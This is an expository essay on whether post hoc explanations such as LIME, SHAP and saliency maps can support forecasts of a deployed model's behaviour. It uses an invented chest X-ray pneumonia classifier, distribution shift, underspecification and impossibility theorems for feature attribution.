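# Can Post Hoc Explanations Support Predictions About How a Deployed Model Will Behave?

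## What is claimed when an explanation is used to predict a model

A post hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's outputs that a separate method, or the model itself, produces after training. People want such accounts because many current models contain no readable rule. A neural network that classifies chest X-rays turns tens of thousands of pixel values into a number, such as 0.9 for "probably pneumonia". It does so using millions of parameters, which are numerical settings that a training procedure has adjusted until the outputs roughly match the labels on past images. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained such a network, with just under seven million parameters, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*.

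A doctor may want an explanation to learn why the software flagged one patient, and an engineer may want one to find a bug. A more ambitious use is to predict how the model will behave. A developer or reviewer inspects explanations for cases collected before release, finds the reasons sensible, and concludes that the model will behave well once hospitals start using it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin made an early case for this use in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). They separated trust in a single prediction from trust in a model, meaning confidence that it will "behave in reasonable ways if deployed". They argued that accuracy on held-out data often overstates accuracy in real use, so whoever decides on release should also look at individual predictions and their explanations.

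### Explaining a model and reading one

Some models need no separate explanation. If a risk score adds two points for fever and one for age over 65, anyone who reads it can see exactly how it works. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, *Science*, 2021) calls such models "interpretable". It reserves "explainable" for a black box to which developers have added a second algorithm that supplies reasons. The black box still makes the decision. The added algorithm only fits a simpler function to the black box's outputs, often just for inputs close to a single case.

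Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that an explanation that matched the black box everywhere would equal the black box, and nobody would need the original any more. A simplified stand-in must therefore be wrong for some inputs. This argument applies less to methods that report an exact quantity, such as a gradient, where the doubt is about what the quantity means. Even for models meant to be readable, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, repeats a warning that "inherently interpretable" is itself a claim that someone has to verify.

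### An invented pneumonia classifier

Suppose developers pool 10,000 chest X-rays from Hospital A, a referral center with many very sick patients, and 10,000 from Hospital B, an outpatient clinic. Radiologists have found pneumonia in 30% of A's images and 2% of B's. Only Hospital A's technicians place a small metal letter in the corner of every frame, so this marker appears on 3,000 of the 3,200 pneumonia images (94%) and 7,000 of the 16,800 others (42%).

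A network trained on this pool can reduce its errors by responding to the lungs, the marker, or both. The marker is a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. The developers set aside a random fifth of the images, find that the network does well on them, and look at explanations for a few dozen of them.

The numbers are made up but plausible. Zech and colleagues worked with one hospital where 34.2% of X-rays had a pneumonia label and another where 1.2% did. A network they trained to identify the hospital an X-ray came from responded strongly to the metal tokens that technicians put in the image corner, and several of their pneumonia models did worse at hospitals outside the training data. In the real case, cropping out the token would not have removed the cue, because on average nearly three quarters of an image's subregions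 were each enough to identify the hospital on their own.

### The main kinds of explanation

Feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its contribution to one output. Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, divide these methods into those that perturb the input and those that compute a gradient. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, perturbs. It cuts an image into patches of similar pixels, grays out random sets of patches, runs the classifier on each altered copy, and fits a small linear model to the results. Copies closer to the original count for more. In symbols, LIME picks the simple model $g$ that minimizes

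$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g),$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far $g$ departs from $f$ around the image $x$, $\pi_x$ sets the weight of nearby copies, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. The weights in $g$ are the explanation. For the invented classifier, a large weight on the corner patch would point to the marker.

A saliency map scores individual pixels. In its basic form, it uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The scores form a heat map over the X-ray. Rudin objects that such a map shows which region of the image the network is sensitive to, but not what the network does with that region.

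SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applies a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payout among players. The players are the features and the payout is the model's output. Feature $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

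Here $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ runs over every subset that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's average output when only the features in $S$ are known. The bracket is the change from adding feature $i$, and the factorials weight the brackets so that $\phi_i$ is the average change over all orders of adding the features. Lundberg and Lee show that these are the only additive scores that meet three conditions: the scores account for the whole output, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model makes its contribution larger.

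Two features are enough to see the formula at work. Reduce the invented classifier to a yes-or-no for opacity (a white patch in the lung) and a yes-or-no for the marker. Let its output be 0.1 with neither, 0.3 with opacity alone, 0.5 with the marker alone and 0.9 with both. The image to explain has both. Take reference images in which each feature is present half the time, independently of the other. Then:

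- $v(\varnothing) = (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.9)/4 = 0.45$
- $v(\text{opacity}) = (0.3 + 0.9)/2 = 0.6$
- $v(\text{marker}) = (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.7$
- $v(\text{both}) = 0.9$

With two features every weight is one half, so

$$\phi_{\text{marker}} = \tfrac12(0.7 - 0.45) + \tfrac12(0.9 - 0.6) = 0.275,$$
$$\phi_{\text{opacity}} = \tfrac12(0.6 - 0.45) + \tfrac12(0.9 - 0.7) = 0.175.$$

The scores add up to 0.45, the difference between this output and the average output. The marker contributed more than the lung opacity. But the scores depend on the reference images as well as on the model. For the same model and X-ray, the same formula would give 0.23 for the marker and 0.19 for opacity if the two agreed in 80% of the reference images, as they might at hospitals like A and B.

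Concept-based methods explain a model using concepts a person would recognize instead of pixels. In TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), an analyst collects images that show a concept, such as a chest tube, and finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates them from random images. The analyst then measures how often a small step in that direction raises the pneumonia score. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced the method, stresses that the analyst can choose the concept after training.

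Training-example ranking orders the training images by an estimate of how much the output would differ if the model had been trained without that image. If the top-ranked images for a marked X-ray came mostly from Hospital A and their lungs looked nothing like those in the X-ray, that would be a reason for suspicion.

Other researchers may train a small classifier, called a probe, on the network's internal activity to see what information is present, or they may disable part of the network (ablation) and see how its behavior changes. A probe alone does not show that the network uses the information. Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024), in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, describe work in which a probe could recover patients' race from a disease classifier's internal features, which left open whether the classifier used race in its diagnoses.

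A language model can also write out reasoning before or alongside its answer, such as "there is an opacity in the left lower lobe, so pneumonia is likely". This is the only kind of explanation that the model itself writes. It is also the easiest kind to read, but that is no evidence that it matches the model's computation.

### Validation data and distribution shift

Validation data are labeled cases that developers hold out from training and use to check the model before deployment. Machine-learning researchers often split them further. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, distinguish a validation set, which developers consult during training, from a test set, which they should use only afterwards. The difference is minor for predicting behavior elsewhere, since both sets usually come from the same pool as the training images. Mukundan, Gupta and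 Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that a random split can leave the same artefact in both parts of the data. In the invented case, the marker tracks pneumonia in the held-out fifth just as it does in the rest, so a network that relies on the marker scores well there too.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used for validation and the data the model receives in deployment. For an image $X$ with label $Y$, the joint distribution factors as $P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)P(X) = P(X \mid Y)P(Y)$, and shifts are usually named according to which factor changes.

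In a shift of inputs, or covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. For example, a hospital might buy a new X-ray machine with stronger contrast, or its patients might get older. A given image would still have the same label, but the model may now receive kinds of images that were rare in its training data. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) cites a breast-screening system whose recall rate tripled after a software update to the mammography equipment, although the AI had not changed.

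Label shift changes how often each label occurs, $P(Y)$, but not the distribution of inputs with a given label, $P(X \mid Y)$. For example, when a pneumonia classifier moves from a ward to a walk-in clinic, pneumonia looks the same on X-rays but is rarer. Suppose the classifier detects 90% of pneumonias and wrongly flags 10% of other images. If 30% of patients have pneumonia, 79% of its alarms are correct, but if 2% do, only about 16% are correct. Castro and colleagues note that developers can correct for this shift by reweighting if they know the new frequency.

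Concept shift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, the relation between inputs and labels. In a chest X-ray example from Dombrowski and colleagues, radiologists would have labeled certain patchy, hazy areas as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 but might label them as COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. Reweighting old images doesn't fix this, and developers may have to relabel data.

Moving a model to a new setting tends to mix these changes. If the invented classifier moved to Hospital C, where technicians put the same metal letter on every image and 5% of patients have pneumonia, both the mix of images and the frequency of disease would change. The marker would no longer separate sicker patients from healthier ones. Images from C would be out-of-distribution, while next month's images from A and B would be in-distribution (from the same source as the training and validation data), provided that nothing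 at those hospitals changes.

### Four claims

A reviewer who reads the explanations for the held-out images and declares the classifier ready could be making any of the following claims. Each goes further beyond what the reviewer has seen than the one before it.

1. Single case: on this image, the classifier used the opacity in the left lung.
2. Validation set: across the held-out images, it relies on lung opacity and not on the marker.
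3. Same source: it will rely on lung opacity in the new images that A and B produce.
4. After a shift: at Hospital C, it will still detect pneumonia with acceptable error rates.

The claim about a single case is about faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. It can be hard to establish, but we already have everything needed to check it, because we can alter the image and rerun the model.

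An explanation that holds near one image may not hold near another, so going from single cases to the whole validation set takes an extra step. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and propose an algorithm that picks a small, varied set of cases for people to inspect. The choice of cases can matter a great deal. If most of the inspected X-rays came from Hospital B, whose images have no marker in the corner, graying out the corner of those images would change nothing, and the reviewer would see only lungs. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that common local explanations carry no information about a model's wider behavior without some assumption about the model, such as that its output changes gradually from one input to the next.

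The same-source claim is the first one about future cases, and ordinary sampling can support it. If explanations for 100 images chosen at random from that source are accurate and none shows reliance on the marker, then the rate of reliance on it in that source is below about 3%, at 95% confidence. People still disagree about whether the explanations are accurate enough for this inference and whether reading them helps anyone predict the model's outputs.

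The claim about performance after a shift is about how often the model is right, while the other claims are about which features it uses. A classifier that responds only to lungs can fail at Hospital C if the scanner there renders opacities fainter. A classifier that relies on the marker can keep its accuracy for years if it is used only at Hospitals A and B and their patients stay the same. Even with a fully readable model, a reviewer could work out its output for any X-ray from C and still not know how often that output would be correct, since that depends on C's patients and equipment. Castro and colleagues add that if the two settings can differ in any way at all, performance can be arbitrarily poor, so a claim of this kind means little unless it specifies the shift.

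The dispute is over the two forward-looking claims, especially the one about performance after a shift. The best argument that explanations help is that they let people use knowledge that isn't in the data. A radiologist knows that a metal letter does not cause pneumonia and can foresee that the link will break at another hospital, but the accuracy figures from A and B don't include that fact. However, *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves that an explanation which simplifies a model can agree with it on the training distribution and disagree with it once rare inputs become common. Babic and colleagues argue that regulators of medical AI should examine how a device performs when its intended users operate it and, at least for some higher-risk devices, give more weight to well-designed clinical trials than to whether anyone can explain the system.

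## The argument from explanation to prediction, premise by premise

A reviewer who reads explanations for held-out X-rays and then forecasts good results at Hospital C relies on four premises:

1. The explanations are faithful, so the network really uses the features they show.
2. The validation images exercise the same mechanisms, meaning the same parts of the network's computation, as images from Hospital C will.
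3. Those mechanisms still pick out the same features when the images shift.
4. Those features are as closely connected with pneumonia at Hospital C as they were at A and B.

If all four premises are true, the network should detect about the same share of pneumonias at Hospital C as it did in validation. That share has to come from the validation test, because an explanation contains no error rate. Any one premise can be false while the other three are true, and then the forecast can fail.

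### One false premise at a time

Suppose the explanations are unfaithful, so the heat maps highlight the lungs but the network responds to the metal letter in the corner. Anyone who trusted the maps would be reassured that lung opacities mean the same thing at Hospital C as at A and B. But technicians at C put the letter on every image, so the network flags every patient. Even a careful reviewer can make this mistake, because several theorems show that common attribution methods can mislead about what a model uses.

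Faithful explanations don't help if none of the inspected images triggers the mechanism that later causes errors. Suppose 40 of the 20,000 pooled images show a pacemaker, nearly all of them from patients with pneumonia, and the network has learned to treat a pacemaker as a sign of the disease. A reviewer who inspects 50 random held-out images has about a 90% chance of seeing no pacemaker. If Hospital C treats many heart patients, false alarms will be common there. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives a similar example in which engineers test a self-driving car on data with few snowy roads, but its owner lives where nearly every trip is snowy.

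A mechanism can also stop detecting the feature it used to detect. If Hospital C's software stored X-rays with the gray scale reversed, so that bone was black and air was white, the network would miss opacities because it learned to find them as bright patches in dark lungs. A radiologist would still see the opacities, and they would still indicate pneumonia.

Finally, the feature can stop being a reliable sign of the disease. If many of Hospital C's patients have scars from old tuberculosis, the network may detect opacities as well as before, and the maps may correctly show that it uses them. But many of those opacities will be scars, and the alarms they cause will be false.

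Developers can check only the first premise on the data they have. The other three are about images from Hospital C, and the last is mostly about patients.

### Two models that agree on every validation image

Validation data can also leave open which feature a model uses. Suppose the classifier has only two yes-or-no features, the disease sign $d$ (an opacity) and the marker $m$. Suppose also that $m = d$ in every validation image and that both equal 1 in 16% of them, the share of pneumonia in the invented pool. Model D outputs $d$ and model M outputs $m$. They give the same answer on every validation image, so any accuracy figure computed from those images is the same for both. At Hospital C, where every image has the marker, model D's output still matches the disease sign, but model M classifies every patient as having pneumonia.

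Whether SHAP scores separate them depends on how the analyst defines $v(S)$, the average output when only the features in $S$ are known. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, set out the two main options. The conditional version averages over real cases that share the known feature values:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S].$$

The interventional version, in its usual form, fixes the known features and draws the others from the whole dataset, whether or not the combination ever occurs:

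$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})].$$

For an image with both the opacity and the marker, the values are:

| | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(d)$ | $v(m)$ | $v(d,m)$ | $\phi_d$ | $\phi_m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional, model D or M | 0.16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Interventional, model D | 0.16 | 1 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Interventional, model M | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.84 |

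In the conditional row, either feature determines the other, so both models output 1 once one feature is known. Each feature therefore gets $\tfrac12(1 - 0.16) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.42$. The two models must get the same scores because conditional values depend only on a model's outputs for cases that occur, and the models agree on all of those. Taufiq and colleagues note that, because of this, changes to the model outside the data don't affect conditional scores, but two correlated features can share credit when the model uses only one.

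The interventional version gives the correct answer for both models. To compute $v(m)$ for model D, it sets $m = 1$ and draws $d$ from the dataset. In 84% of draws $d = 0$, which produces an image with a marker and no opacity. No validation image looks like that, and models D and M give different outputs for it. The method works because it runs the model on new inputs. A developer could learn the same thing by pasting a metal letter onto a healthy patient's X-ray and checking whether the output changes.

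Researchers disagree about which version to use. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional values for almost every purpose because conditional values confuse association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that interventional values depend on the model's behavior on inputs that never occur in real data. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) raises the same concern and finds that interventional scores can hide a model's dependence on sensitive features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice should depend on the application. For a forecast about Hospital C, the interventional version seems clearly better, since C will supply healthy patients with markers. But it also queries many combinations that no hospital will produce, and the model's behavior on those can distort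 the scores.

### A rule that applies only to a new scanner

Interventional scores recombine feature values that the data already contain. They can't reach a value that no validation image has. Let $s$ measure the grain of an image, which depends on the type of scanner. It lies between 0 and 0.1 for every image from A and B, and near 1 for a newer scanner that only Hospital C owns. Model D ignores $s$. Model G follows the rule

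$$g(d, m, s) = \begin{cases} d & \text{if } s < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if } s \ge 0.5. \end{cases}$$

Model G matches model D at A and B and misses every pneumonia on the new scanner. Let $R$ be the region of inputs with $s$ below 0.5, which contains every validation image and every modest alteration of one. Inside $R$ the two models have the same outputs and gradients, and neither output changes as $s$ varies. Any method that uses only outputs and gradients from inside $R$, however sophisticated, must therefore return identical explanations for the two models. This includes saliency maps and both kinds of SHAP score, as well as LIME unless graying out patches reproduces the grain of the new scanner.

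Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove a theorem using a similar pair of models. They take a feature that is zero throughout the certification data and give one of the models a weight $W$ on it. The two models then agree on accuracy, calibration and every other statistic of their outputs on those data, but their outputs differ when the feature becomes active in deployment. They conclude that certifying a model against this kind of failure requires access to how the model works, and they propose a gradient-based check. It works in their example because the output has slope $W$ in the unused feature even where the feature is zero. It would fail on model G, which is flat in $s$ near all the data. The theorem also assumes that testers only use sampled data. Someone who could switch the feature on and rerun the model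 would find the difference from the outputs alone.

If the new scanner is rare at A and B instead of absent, testing can in principle find the problem, but it may take a lot of images. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of test images from the new scanner, $\delta$ its share in deployment, and $L$ the difference in a bad model's error rate between the two kinds of image. Srivastava proves that no way of estimating the deployment error rate from $n$ random test images can guarantee an average error below

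$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

Suppose one image in 10,000 at A and B comes from the new scanner, all of C's images do, and the error rate on images from that scanner is 60 percentage points higher. With the 4,000 held-out images, the bound is about 10 percentage points. The developers would need about 30,000 held-out images to have a 95% chance of including even one from the new scanner.

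In principle, this result does not apply to methods that examine the network's weights. Two networks with the same architecture and weights compute the same function, so networks that implement D and G must have different weights. The weights also determine the output for every possible image, including images from future scanners. An analyst might find a unit that is inactive on every validation image but would strongly affect the output if active, and work out what kind of input would activate it. Disabling that unit and rerunning the validation images would reveal nothing, because the unit is inactive on all of them.

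In practice this is hard. A network may have millions of weights and many inactive units, most of them harmless, and the analyst has to recognize the one that matters. Srivastava calculates how many samples an analyst with access to the weights would need, but assumes the analyst already has a probe that detects the trigger better than chance and can use data from deployment. Reading the weights also doesn't establish the fourth premise, because the weights don't show whether an opacity at Hospital C is pneumonia or an old scar.

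The choice between D and G is a version of Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction from the 1950s. Goodman defined "grue" to cover things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every green emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green". Model G has the same structure, with a new scanner in place of the date. Most people would bet on D over G, perhaps because they expect training to find the simpler rule. That expectation is a belief about how networks learn, and it did not come from the explanations.

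### Networks that differ only in their random seed

That belief is partly testable. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many distinct models with equally strong test performance. In their basic experiment, they train the same kind of network on the same data several times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They then compare the resulting models on kinds of data missing from the standard test set.

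*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) summarizes results for fifty image classifiers that performed practically the same on a standard test set of photographs. On pixelated, blurred or otherwise corrupted copies of those photographs, the classifiers' accuracy on some tests varied by orders of magnitude more than on the clean ones.

The medical experiments followed the same plan. One set of networks learned to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. D'Amour and Heller report that when researchers tested these networks on a type of camera missing from the training data, performance varied more by seed than the standard tests would have suggested. Another set classified skin conditions with stable overall performance across seeds, but performance on patients with certain estimated skin types varied. Models that predict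 acute kidney injury from health records differed by seed in how much they relied on signals of hospital operations rather than the patient's physiology.

So something like the situation of models D and G does occur in practice, although ordinary training produced differences of degree and not a hidden switch. Both imaging pipelines were research systems that the developers had validated only on randomly held-out data. These comparisons also used test results on new images, so they don't settle whether explanations of the original images would have identified the worse networks. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that they would, but real networks may leave traces that model G does not.

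In the original pool of X-rays from Hospitals A and B, the marker carried extra information about the label, so training rewarded the network for using it. When $m = d$ exactly, the problem is underspecification instead. Both features fit the training data equally well, and which one the network uses may depend on the seed. More data from the same two hospitals would not fix either problem.

### The asthma rule

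The best example in favor of the inference is about predicting deaths from pneumonia. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe a project from the mid-1990s that aimed to estimate each patient's risk of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor.)

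A less accurate method in the same project learned readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls asking the project's doctors about this rule. They considered asthma a serious risk factor but said the pattern was probably real, because patients with asthma would have gone straight into the hospital, possibly into intensive care. That care worked so well that these patients died less often than others. If a hospital had used the score to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld from patients with asthma the care that had lowered their risk.

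People foresaw this harm by reading the model. Test accuracy could not have revealed it, because the test patients with asthma had received the same intensive care. The rule was therefore correct about them, and a model that learned it scored better.

But the forecast of harm to patients was conditional on doctors using the score to choose treatment. Caruana (2022) writes in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the same model is a good one for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. An insurer may only want to know what happens to patients under the usual care. The rule itself contained neither the reason asthma patients did well, which doctors supplied, nor the plan to change their care, which came from the purpose of the project.

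The model was also readable, so nobody had to explain it post hoc. The team never looked inside the neural network to find the asthma rule. They reasoned that if the rule learner had found it, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". They knew several ways to repair that error, and rejected the network mostly because they could not tell what else it had learned. It might, for example, also have rated pregnant women as low-risk because they too had received aggressive treatment.

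Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on 14,199 patients from the project. The model adds up one curve for each of 46 features and a few terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests, a standard black-box method, so readability did not reduce accuracy here. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the researchers could remove it by deleting one term. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers only suspect that early and aggressive care explains these patterns, and they recommend investigating further before anyone edits them.

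A post hoc method might have revealed the same pattern in the neural network. Its inputs had names such as "asthma", and a consistently negative SHAP score for asthma would have surprised a doctor as much as the written rule. I think this supports using post hoc explanations for data with named features, provided the scores are faithful. It applies less well to X-rays, where a heat map marks a region and the doctor has to guess the rule.

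The asthma case also involves a prediction of failure, which is much easier to support than a prediction of success. A reviewer who finds one harmful rule can predict harm to the patients it affects, whatever else the model contains. To predict good behavior, the reviewer needs to know that no such rule will matter in deployment, including rules that none of the inspected cases triggered.

### Knowledge from outside the model

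Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, examine a related inference in science. A researcher trains an accurate model of a phenomenon, obtains a faithful explanation of the model, and concludes that the phenomenon works the way the explanation describes. Oh and Jin argue that this conclusion doesn't follow, even if the model is perfectly accurate and the explanation is perfectly faithful. Accuracy measures how well the model's outputs match outcomes in the world, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the model. The model's internal structure could still differ from the structure of the phenomenon, because two models with different structures can have identical outputs.

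They criticize claims about mechanisms, but accept that a good track record can justify believing a model's predictions without knowing why it makes them. This view, held by the philosopher Juan Durán, is known as computational reliabilism. A model that was right about every possible X-ray would also be right at Hospital C, however strange its reasons. So the argument doesn't rule out forecasting, but it does apply to the fourth premise, because whether a feature will stay connected with a disease depends on what causes both.

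One of their cases is close to models D and M. Suppose that the way technicians position patients for a chest X-ray tracks the diagnosis in every population that anyone can test. A model that relies on positioning then passes every external validation, and so does a model that relies on signs of the disease. A single patient who is sick but positioned like a healthy person could distinguish the two models, but by assumption no such patient turns up. Someone has to obtain such a case deliberately, by editing an image or by finding a ward that positions everyone the same way. Either step requires knowing in advance what positioning is and where it would stop tracking the disease.

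I think this case also shows that a faithful explanation could reveal the model's use of positioning when no available test would. But as Oh and Jin stress, spurious and genuine features look the same in an explanation, so a person with medical knowledge has to tell them apart.

Other philosophers see more value in explanations, under similar conditions. According to Oh and Jin, Emily Sullivan holds that opaque models can supply possible explanations of a phenomenon when other evidence links the model to it, and Carlos Zednik defends explanation methods as tools for exploration. In the classifier example, a heat map that highlights the marker would give developers a hypothesis to test on unmarked images. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) goes further and argues that imperfect approximations can still give justified scientific understanding, though it concedes that researchers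 rarely have a correct explanation to compare them with.

Koskinen argues that such methods don't give researchers what they need to evaluate whether a result is valid. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) replies that common post hoc methods do give developers ways to check an automatic classifier's decisions. Even if Peters is right, checking decisions about known cases mainly supports the first premise, and a forecast for Hospital C would still need the other three.

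Developers can also put outside knowledge into a model before training, for example by balancing the training images so that the marker no longer tracks the disease. Oh and Jin reply that any insight into the phenomenon then comes from the developers' assumption, not the explanation. That matters to a scientist who hopes to discover a mechanism, but a hospital that only wants correct diagnoses has less reason to care where the knowledge came from, as long as it is true of its own patients.

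## Whether explanations report what the model computes

Developers can check whether explanations are faithful before they release a model, because they have the network and can rerun it as often as they like. But nobody knows what the correct heat map for a network with millions of parameters looks like, so researchers have worked out conditions that any faithful explanation should meet and tested which methods meet them.

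### Maps from a scrambled network

An explanation should at least depend on the network it explains. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this on image classifiers by replacing their weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting nearest the output and continuing until every weight was random. After each step, the researchers recomputed the saliency map and compared it with the original. A fully randomized network retains nothing it learned, so if its map still looks like the original, the original wasn't showing what the network had learned.

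Plain gradient maps changed a lot when the weights were randomized, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer to draw a coarse heat map. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network. Its maps barely changed, even when all the weights were random, and looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that needs no network or training data. For the invented pneumonia classifier, such a map might outline the ribs, the heart and the metal letter regardless of what the network does with them.

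Adebayo and colleagues also trained new networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorized the labels of more than 95% of their training images but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, much as it would for a network trained on the correct labels.

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the result by the difference between the two images. After the researchers randomized several blocks of layers, people could still make out a bird in the map, because multiplying by the pixel values lets the picture itself show through. But the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the label, lost any relation to the original signs almost immediately.

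Some later work disputes the original finding about guided backpropagation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the test's outcome depends on the task. When an image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. Perhaps a photograph with one obvious object is a poor test, since almost any map will outline that object. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) agrees more closely with the original results, finding that every method that did not modify the gradients was sensitive to randomization.

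Developers of newer methods often run the test themselves. The maps in *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) change as the weights are randomized, and so do those in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which builds the maps into the classifier. But the test is easy to pass. A map can depend on every weight in the network and still attribute a prediction to the lungs when it was based on the marker.

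### What a score implies about a changed image

To predict the model's behavior at Hospital C, a reviewer wants to know how the output would change if the image were different, for example if the marker were fainter. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in general, a reviewer can't answer such questions with a large family of attribution methods. Two properties define this family, which includes SHAP and integrated gradients.

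Let $\Phi(f, \mu, x)_j$ be the score of feature $j$ for model $f$ and input $x$, where $\mu$ is the distribution of reference inputs. A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between this output and the average output:

$$\sum_j \Phi(f, \mu, x)_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)].$$

A method is linear if it treats features separately whenever the model does. That is, if $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, then feature $j$ gets the score it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model:

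$$\Phi(f, \mu, x)_j = \Phi(f_j, \mu_j, x_j).$$

Both properties sound desirable, but together they can hide what a reviewer wants to know. Suppose the brightness $b$ of the marker runs from 0 to 1, with all values equally common in the reference images, and that the classifier's output is a lung term plus some function $h(b)$. Linearity lets us ignore the lung term. Completeness then fixes the marker's score at $h(b) - \mathbb{E}[h(B)]$, where $B$ is the brightness in a random reference image. For an X-ray with $b = 0.5$, four possible versions of $h$ give these results:

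| $h(b)$ | Score of the marker | Effect of a slightly brighter marker |
|---|---|---|
| $0.2$ everywhere | $0.2 - 0.2 = 0$ | None |
| $0.4b$ | $0.2 - 0.2 = 0$ | Output rises |
| $0.4(1-b)$ | $0.2 - 0.2 = 0$ | Output falls |
| $0.2$ up to $b = 0.6$, then $0$ | $0.2 - 0.12 = 0.08$ | None |

The score can be zero whether the marker raises the output, lowers it or has no effect. In the last row, the score is positive even though small changes in brightness have no effect. The score compares this X-ray with an average over other X-rays, and that average doesn't determine how the output changes near $b = 0.5$.

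The theorem makes this general. Suppose a reviewer uses the scores to choose between two descriptions of how the output responds to a feature within some distance of $x$, such as "flat" and "rising". Specificity is the chance of choosing "flat" when that is correct, and sensitivity is the chance of choosing "rising" when that is correct, each for the least favorable model. Then for any rule the reviewer might use,

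$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

A coin flip already achieves 1. Like the table, the proof keeps the model's behavior near $x$ fixed and changes the function elsewhere until the score takes any chosen value. This requires a feature with more than a few possible values and a class of models flexible enough to allow such changes, which includes neural networks of moderate size. Interventional SHAP could tell models D and M apart earlier because their features were yes-or-no, which left nowhere else to change the function.

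The theorem is about the least favorable model, so the scores might be more informative for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They used the scores to guess whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image results are weaker evidence against heat maps than they seem, because each feature was a single pixel and a metal letter covers many pixels.

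Some questions and models escape the theorem. If the model is linear, most attribution methods recover its behavior correctly. For a small enough change to the input, the plain gradient gives the right answer, because that is what a gradient measures. And anyone who can run the model can skip the scores and test the change directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes when the output can't change faster than $L$ per unit of the feature. To detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$, $n$ random trials succeed with probability at least

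$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

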